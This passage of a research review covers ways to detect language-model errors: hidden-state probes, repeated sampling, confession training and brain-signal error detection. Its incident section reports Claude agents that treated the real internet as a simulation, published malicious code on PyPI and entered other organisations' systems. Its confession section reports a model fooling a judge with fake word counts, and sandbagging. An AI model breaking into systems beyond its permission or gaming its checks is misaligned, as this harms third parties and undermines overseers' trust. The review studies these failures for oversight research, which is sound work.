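A misread instruction is harder to classify. Suppose someone asks what share of a company's revenue came from exports, and the model calculates how much exports grew. Every step can be correct and follow from the one before. The model could find the error by rereading the question, which is still in the prompt. But if it only checks its answer against its first interpretation, it will find nothing wrong, just as people who misread faint letters had no reason to doubt their key press.

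### Misleading associations

Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such errors are hard to detect because the model produces them the same way it recalls facts.

The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 incomplete sentences of this kind. To test whether a wrong answer depended on the sentence's subject, such as Obama, they blocked the model from using the subject's tokens and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

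They then tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on how much the last token draws on the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
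| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A subject's page views alone separate unassociated errors from right answers almost as well as the probes do, so the probes may mostly detect whether the subject is familiar. Familiarity doesn't help detect associated errors, which mainly concern well-known subjects. They made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true.

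The way the researchers sorted the errors partly guarantees this result. An error counts as associated only if the model relied on the subject more than it does for an average right answer, so these errors resemble right answers in that respect by definition. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that associated errors also resemble right answers when the researchers disrupt other parts of the processing.

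An AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance, so the hidden states differ somewhat between these errors and correct answers. The best probe read the last token of the incomplete sentence, just before the model answered. Orgad and colleagues and Kumaran and colleagues found useful signals at the answer itself or just after it, so probing later might catch more of these errors. We also don't know how many of them were slips, because the researchers sorted errors by what the answer depended on, not by whether the model could answer correctly when asked another way.

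Their second experiment is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a linear probe. They trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, while keeping 1,000 of its right answers. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse an associated error than a right answer. Training it on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for new ones to only 33%.

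### Confident slips

A model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence when it is able to give the right one. To find such cases, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected trivia questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and put a short introduction before each one. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student who only needs to pass a test is answering the questions. With these introductions, the model got some of the questions wrong.

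The researchers measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the next most probable token, and by how much the meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly. For each measure, they found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors had confidence above that threshold. About 20% of the errors had a probability above 0.5 in Mistral 7B, and above 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions.

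Any imperfect threshold will misclassify some errors, so these percentages alone aren't surprising. But many of the same confident errors occurred with both introductions. In the instruction-following Mistral, the two sets of confident errors on one dataset overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for same-sized random samples of its errors. This suggests that the confident errors have systematic causes.

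Even a reminder to be accurate can trigger such errors. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3.1 8B first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Across three models and several kinds of prompt introduction, 3 to 14% of reliably correct answers became wrong.

These errors show that a model can give a wrong answer that looks confident even when it has the information to answer correctly. Its hidden states may still contain an error signal, since a probe trained on one kind of introduction was able to detect errors produced by another. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* deliberately leaves out errors in which the model is certain of a wrong answer that it represents as correct, which we would expect to be the hardest to detect.

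### Errors the model repeats every time

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing those errors. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered questions about company accounts, such as how much a figure had changed from one year to the next. Each model answered each question once, then eight more times with some randomness. Wang called an answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it.

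On FinQA, the larger of the two datasets, 15 to 23% of the confident answers were wrong. The model gave the same answer in all eight repeats, which suggests that most of these errors weren't random slips, though it might have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently.

Linear probes separated the confident errors from confident right answers with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77. The best of the measures based on the model's output, which included asking it whether its answer was true, reached only 0.55 to 0.63. Many errors that a model repeats every time therefore leave a signal inside it that a probe can detect.

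But 0.5 is too low a baseline for these probes. Wang trained one on a copy of a model with random weights, which had learned nothing, and it still reached about 0.63 across all answers by using surface features of the text. A probe that read the hidden state before the model began its answer also achieved most of the gain over the output measures, and reading the answer as well added at most 0.04. This suggests that the probes mostly recognise questions that the model tends to get wrong, much as a probe could learn to recognise the unreliable chapter. Such a probe is still useful, but it is weak evidence that the model has registered an error in its answer.

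The probes had their largest advantage on errors where the model applied the wrong operation to the right numbers from the accounts, or gave an answer with the wrong sign. Misreading a question would often lead to the wrong operation, so misreadings seem to leave some signal. But a model could also understand the question and choose the wrong formula, and the results don't separate these cases.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compared existing detection methods. Among those based on uncertainty, methods that read internal states were best at detecting confabulated answers. Methods that look for doubt in the model's words were worst, because confabulated answers don't express any.

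### True, or only taken to be true

A probe that detects errors may respond to what is true or to what the model treats as true. A *correctness probe* should flag false statements, while a *belief probe* should flag statements that contradict what the model otherwise treats as true, for example when it answers questions or reasons about the subject.

The two agree about most statements:

| The model states that the capital of Australia is | The model takes the capital to be | Correctness probe | Belief probe |
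|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Pass | Pass |
| Sydney, because a user told it to lie | Canberra | Flag | Flag |
| Sydney | Sydney | Flag | Pass |
| Canberra, because a user told it to lie | Sydney | Pass | Flag |

If researchers train a probe on simple facts the model has learned, all their examples will be like those in the first two rows, and they can't tell from these which kind of probe they have. A probe that scores perfectly on them might detect lies very well and still miss every honest error.

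One experiment in *HACK* separates what a model has learned from what is true, although the paper doesn't test the two kinds of probe directly. The researchers steered each model's internal activity away from its average pattern for wrong answers and towards the one for right answers. They did this separately for slips, which were wrong answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly six times out of six, and for errors on questions it had got wrong all six times. On trivia questions, the steering corrected 13 to 21% of the slips, depending on the model and the introduction, but only 5 to 7% of the other errors.

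A direction that contained the truth itself should have helped with both. This one mostly brought out answers the model already had. The 5 to 7% may be lucky guesses, or facts the model had learned but failed to produce in six attempts.

A more direct test would be to train a model on invented false facts until it used them reliably, then have it state some of them sincerely and deny others on instruction. A belief probe should flag only the denials, even though they are true and the sincere statements are false. If it flagged only the sincere statements, it would have to be using information other than what the model had learned to treat as true.

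### Moving a probe to a new task

A probe that detects a signal meaning "this answer is wrong" should work on any task, while one that detects a clue about where errors tend to occur may not. How well a probe transfers to new tasks is therefore some evidence about what it detects.

Small changes seem to do little harm to a probe's performance. *HACK* trained a probe on Llama's errors under one kind of introduction and tested it under another, where it performed within 5% of a probe trained on the second kind. But all the questions came from the same trivia dataset.

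In Wang's experiment, moving a probe between FinQA and TAT-QA, another set of questions about company accounts, reduced its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. Probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on reached 0.73 to 0.79 across all answers. A loss of 0.16 would reduce even the best of these to 0.63, about the same as the probe on the random network. Wang contrasts this with an earlier study of GPT-2 XL, a much older model, in which a probe transferred almost perfectly between two sets of template-generated questions.

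Larger changes can remove the signal completely, as when the trivia probe in *No Answer Needed* failed on maths word problems. These results suggest that most current probes rely heavily on features of the questions they were trained on. But a model could also represent errors differently on different tasks. A probe trained on one task would then fail on another, even though the model had a genuine error signal for both.

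### Agents that took the real internet for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models were working as agents on security exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a piece of secret information. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. These were pre-release tests, so the models didn't have the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

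In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a package of malicious code on PyPI, an open online library that supplies most of the add-on software for the programming language Python. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

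The model had the information it needed. The researchers showed other copies of the model each result from the run on its own and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, while the model's reasoning in the original run clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. Asking the copies directly explains part of this gap. But the original reasoning described 72% of the results as part of the simulation, so the model wasn't just ignoring whether the system was real. By this report's standard, the error was closer to a slip than to a missing-information error.

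Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with two tools. The first, a natural language autoencoder, describes in words what a hidden state represents. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, the description indicated that it was real, although the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. The second tool measures how closely a hidden state resembles those that usually come before a given word. With it, Anthropic found activity linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

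Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state, which seems right. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would describe an actual simulation as real. The descriptions might also reflect the evidence in front of the model and not a conclusion about it. When the model opened a genuine payment page, its hidden state could have represented the page as genuine-looking without any part of the model representing the internet as real.

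Mythos 5 sometimes acknowledged the danger when the researchers paused the run, which they did at many points, and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. It did so up to 88% of the time shortly after deciding to upload the package, but only about 15% of the time by its 250th action, and almost never when it published the package more than a thousand actions later. So whether this counts as a noticed error depends on when the model is asked.

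Noticing the error might not have stopped the model. The researchers replayed the moment before it committed to its plan, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as without the evidence. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when it received an explicit message that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

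Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found a similar pattern in simulations of a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An internal signal that the targets were real could have contradicted the model's reasoning in such cases, but it wouldn't have reliably predicted whether the model attacked.

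Another of Anthropic's incidents, involving an unreleased research model, looks more like honest error. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a complete replica. Its reading of the evidence was biased, since it treated 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while another copy that saw the same observations one at a time treated 66% that way. When the researchers replayed this period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

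At one point, the internal descriptions suggested that this model was making excuses to continue after it had established that its internet access was real. Otherwise, the researchers found no sign in its original reasoning that it believed the environment was real without saying so. Because the tools are so unreliable, this is only weak evidence that no such signal existed.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that it had reached a real company's website, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had nearly the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had given it permission and whether this covered a real company, it always conceded that it had no permission. The second question was leading, so the answer may not reveal much about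 what the model had assumed before.

Changing the evidence is more informative. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years did not change how often Opus 4.7 acted against its website. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate from 69% of replays to 23%. A probe for whether the model believed its target was real would have shown no conflict with its reasoning, because the model was right about that. Researchers would have needed to look for an internal signal about permission to catch this error.

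## How can failures that a model does not notice be caught?

People can catch errors that a model does not notice by checking its answers and actions against facts about the world. Checking against a list of the computers that Claude Opus 4.7 was allowed to enter would have revealed its error about permission, whatever its hidden states contained. People can also ask the model about its answer, read its hidden states with a probe, or compare several of its answers to the same question. These methods use different information, so they catch different errors.

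### Which errors each method can reach

| Error | Asking the model | Reading hidden states | Comparing several answers | Checking against the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slip, such as copying 48 as 84 | Sometimes | Often | Yes, unless the model repeats the slip | Yes |
| A guess about something unfamiliar | Sometimes | Often | Usually, because guesses vary | Yes, if a record exists |
| A falsehood the model learned as fact | Rarely | Only through clues such as the subject | No | Yes, if the record is right |
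| A misread question | Rarely | Sometimes | Only if some answers rest on the right reading | Only if the check starts from the original question |

Researchers usually compare answers by sampling 10 or 15 of them and grouping them by meaning. If a model gives an obscure poet's birthplace as Leeds, then York, then Hull, it is probably guessing. If it says Leeds every time and Leeds is wrong, this method won't catch the error.

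In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions, and separated the errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from those that varied. Their probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and question sets.

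| Method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Comparing several answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Comparing answers scores poorly in the last column because the researchers chose only errors with perfect agreement, while some right answers had less. The probes look much better, but their AUROC on repeated errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when the researchers trained them on one question set and tested them on the other.

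How often a model repeats its errors therefore matters. In Tan and colleagues' tests on science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied than smaller models, but about as many repeated ones. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that the share of wrong answers on which all samples agreed in meaning ranged from 39% to 99% across datasets. Token probabilities can catch some of these errors. Even when all the samples agreed, the model was typically less certain of its wrong answers than of its right ones on six of seven datasets. But on those six, it was more certain of between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers than of the typical right answer.

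The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may make this worse. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that assistant models repeated 68.4% of their most confident errors in further samples. Comparing a model's answers distinguished right ones from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 before this training and 0.51 after it. The second figure is surprisingly low, since the method worked well in Tan and colleagues' experiment on errors that varied between samples. It may reflect a sample with many confident answers.

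External checks can catch errors whether or not the model has represented them internally. A program can test whether a sum reaches its target, whether a route on a map is valid, or whether code passes its tests. But many answers are hard to test, and a test can check the wrong thing. If a model misreads a question about exports and calculates their growth instead of their share of revenue, checking the calculation in a spreadsheet will confirm the growth figure without revealing the misreading.

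### A thousand answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 75.5% accuracy, as Kumaran and colleagues measured for Gemma. It gets 245 wrong. If it then judges its answers as Gemma did, it accepts 68% of the wrong ones, so it misses about 167 errors and flags about 78. It also flags about 15 correct answers.

Making the model readier to report errors would catch more of them, but it would also flag more right answers. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, the model would flag about 196 of the errors and about 151 right answers.

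The example now adds a probe that flags 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, both invented rates. A person checks every answer that the model or the probe flags. If the probe's misses are independent of the model's, the probe catches 67 more errors, which is 40% of the 167 that the model accepted. If the misses overlap as much as possible, the 98 errors that the probe flags include all 78 that the model had already flagged, so the probe adds only 20.

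| | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict alone | 78 | 167 | 15 |
| Plus a probe that flags 40% of errors, independent misses | 145 | 100 | 52 |
| Plus the same probe, overlapping misses | 98 | 147 | 52 |
| Plus a probe that flags 55% of errors, overlapping misses | 135 | 110 | 52 |

(For simplicity, the probes' false alarms are independent of the model's in every row.)

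The probe in the last row is better on its own. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.89, compared with 0.84 for the other probe. But together with the model, it catches fewer errors than the weaker probe does when the weaker probe's misses are independent of the model's.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two checkers miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

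$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

In the example, $m_1$ is 0.68 and $m_2$ is 0.60 for the weaker probe. If the misses are uncorrelated, both miss the same 41% of the errors. At a correlation of 0.84, the highest these rates allow, both miss the same 60%.

The formula also implies that a small difference in overlap matters less than a solid gain in accuracy. Raising the correlation by 0.1 adds only about 6 missed errors, while a probe with independent misses that flagged 50% of errors instead of 40% would catch about 17 more. Overlap matters more than accuracy only when it differs a lot between the available checkers.

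How many unnoticed errors a probe catches probably depends a lot on what it was trained to predict. Kumaran and colleagues suggest monitoring the activity at the newline after an answer to decide when a model should revise it. But their main probe closely follows Gemma's verdict, so it would miss nearly the same errors as Gemma. A probe trained on whether answers are correct should catch more of them. To find out how many more, researchers would have to take the errors the model accepts and measure how many the probe flags. An AUROC over all answers doesn't measure this.

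### Training a model to confess

Developers can try to improve the model's own reports instead of adding a second checker. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model was prompted to write a "confession" that listed the instructions its answer should have followed, said whether it had followed each one, and mentioned any uncertainties. A separate model scored the confession for honesty alone, and this score had no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that had cheated could therefore be rewarded for admitting it without losing the reward for its answer.

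Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4% of all cases on average. The share of its failures that went unconfessed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 22% if the model broke them in 20% of cases, and about 9% if it broke them in half.

OpenAI found that almost all unconfessed failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made an error. Confession training therefore seems to work mainly on failures that the model has noticed, or can notice when it looks back.

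One of the experiments shows why. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge model was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to fool it by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the trained model eventually confessed to nearly all of these failures. In a published example, it had already acknowledged in its reasoning that the counts might not be exact.

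Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing expected rewards. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. But if the judge would believe a lie in the confession half the time, and an honest admission more often, admitting the trick has a higher expected reward than lying about it. The argument is sensible, but it assumes that the model knows it cheated, so it gives no reason to expect better reports of errors that the model hasn't noticed.

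Barak and colleagues also report that, in a newer run, training made a model that had misbehaved more likely to say it had broken a specific instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well. Honest confessions remained less likely after confusion than after intentional misbehaviour. They also warn that confessions may not reveal "unknown-unknowns", because a model may answer honestly only the questions people think to ask.

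They haven't yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's. If it does, its confessions probably draw on internal activity left over from producing the answer. Otherwise, it might just be rereading the text, as any other model could.

When training does not reward honest reports, how often a model admits failure can vary widely by chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure 20 times to train a small model to combine four numbers to reach a target number. The model initially tended to admit failure, but the researchers rewarded it only for solving the puzzle. The 20 trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

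Feng and colleagues can't tell whether the silent models had missed their errors or had only failed to report them. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before an admission made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that a checker had found the attempt wrong didn't make them any more consistent. Some of the silence therefore probably came from not starting a report rather than from a lack of evidence. So it is risky to infer from one trained model's silence that models of its kind can't detect an error.

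### Adding a probe to repeated sampling

A probe adds less when other methods have already found the same errors. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a detector from the question, the answer's text, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated samples, and then added a linear probe. They used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to recall the official identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and in the other it answered multiple-choice questions. These are the AUROCs:

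| Task and model | Without hidden states | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Identifiers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

The probe did best on identifiers, but it added almost nothing there. That task was unusually easy, because an answer counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifiers reached 0.983. A real identifier for the wrong weakness counted as correct, so the results are weak evidence about whether the probe can catch plausible errors.

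The probe did help on the multiple-choice questions, which are more relevant. Its benefit for Llama shrank from 0.060 to 0.039 when the detector without hidden states was also given Llama's full explanation. Removing token probabilities and repeated samples increased the probe's contribution but made the combined detector worse. So on these questions, hidden states and the other signals each seem to contain information the others lack.

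### Does a second model make the same errors?

A second model could supply the independent evidence that the first one lacks, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to fail on the same questions, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. But choosing a model from another developer may not help much. When judging other models' outputs, models from different providers are about as correlated as models from the same provider, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026).

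Even a different type of system can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge on grading tasks, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by one judge of that other kind. Some of these may not be errors in the usual sense, because the judges were measured against the opinions of human raters, who may have followed unstated conventions.

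Gorbett and colleagues measured how much it helps to pair models from different families. They had 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge whether claims were true, and trained linear probes on the models' hidden states. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within a family (9.8%). With another type of probe, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within a family (8.4%).

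Using probes instead of the models' stated verdicts made more difference, reducing the share of false claims that both checkers accepted from 13.3% to 9.1% after the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes. Nearly all of this reduction came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the verdicts.

Tan and colleagues' results look more encouraging. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error every time. However, this measures whether Llama would produce the error itself, and a model can accept a wrong answer that it would never have given. Gemma did this with 31% of the plausible wrong answers that GPT-4o had invented.

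In Tan and colleagues' experiment, reading a second model's hidden states helped to detect errors. On the errors that Qwen2.5 7B repeated about science, a probe on its own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that read the same answers scored slightly lower, at 0.813, but combining the two gave 0.845, so the Llama model must have added information that Qwen's hidden states lacked or that the first probe missed. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.874 alone. When the second model was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best combination did not use the original model's hidden states at all.

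So a second model is useful, particularly if it is more capable, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Gorbett and colleagues expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers by showing both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both accept the true claim as well. The check then reveals 6 of the 10 shared errors.

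In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its answers are consistent. We would expect this from a model that has learned a falsehood as fact. The check is therefore least useful for the errors that are also hardest to detect from hidden states.

### Probes in working systems

Developers already use probes in products, though mainly to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to identify requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds little computation because it uses hidden states that the model computes anyway. The researchers used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent uncertain cases to a language model. When about 8% of requests went to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either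 did alone, although the uncertainty in this comparison was large.

The probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design, and the new designs still didn't stop attackers who adapted to them. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), however, found that the small numerical differences caused by running a model at a different batch size or precision don't harm probes that read prompts.

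These successes may not carry over to wrong answers. The evidence that someone wants help with an attack is usually in the request, but the fact that makes an answer wrong may be nowhere in the text or the model. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe less informative, because the model may learn to change what the probe measures without making fewer errors.

The two-step design should still help catch errors. In the example with 1,000 answers, the model and the weaker probe with independent misses flag 197 answers between them. Looking up only those would catch 145 of the 245 errors with about a fifth of the work of checking everything. Finding any of the other 100 errors would require checking unflagged answers.

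### Correcting a machine from its user's brain signals

Engineers have long used error signals from the human brain in a similar way. A brain–computer interface lets someone control a device through recorded brain activity, but it often misinterprets what the person wants. The person's brain responds to the error with a signal called an error-related potential. The device can detect this signal and undo its last action without waiting for the person to report the error. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* explains that these signals occur both when people make errors themselves and when they watch a machine make one.

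Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder (2012), in *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*, tested error detection with 11 people who used EEG to spell words without having to move their eyes. The system recognised error responses on single trials with 89.1% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90. Using these responses to reject wrong selections made spelling 49% faster on average, and the people whose spelling was least accurate gained the most.

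Detecting an error from brain activity is harder when it could happen at any time. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control* (2019), Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz had 15 people steer a robotic arm towards a target. On 30% of trials, the arm stopped unexpectedly, and people regained control if the system detected their brain's response. The system detected 70% of these errors and gave no false alarm on 86.8% of the other trials. At those rates, in 100 trials it would catch 21 of 30 errors and raise false alarms on about 9 of the other 70 trials.

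Results vary widely between experiments. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, reviewed 13 studies of people working with robots and found average accuracies from 54% to 87.2%. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, where a robot learned from people's error responses, detection averaged 90% but ranged from 73% to 98% between people. (These figures are the average of the detection rates for errors and for correct actions.)

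These devices have an advantage that a probe on a language model usually lacks. The user knows which letter they wanted, so their brain can compare the machine's choice with information the machine didn't have. In that respect, reading the user's brain is more like checking the machine's output against the facts than like probing the machine itself.

Users also presumably notice most of these errors, since a wrong letter or a stopped arm is easy to see. So the experiments show that a machine can act on a person's error signal without the person reporting the error, but not that it can catch errors the person has missed. Researchers could test this by having people type with the screen blank, as Pinet and Nozari did, and checking whether a device can pick out the individual wrong keystrokes that the typists don't report.
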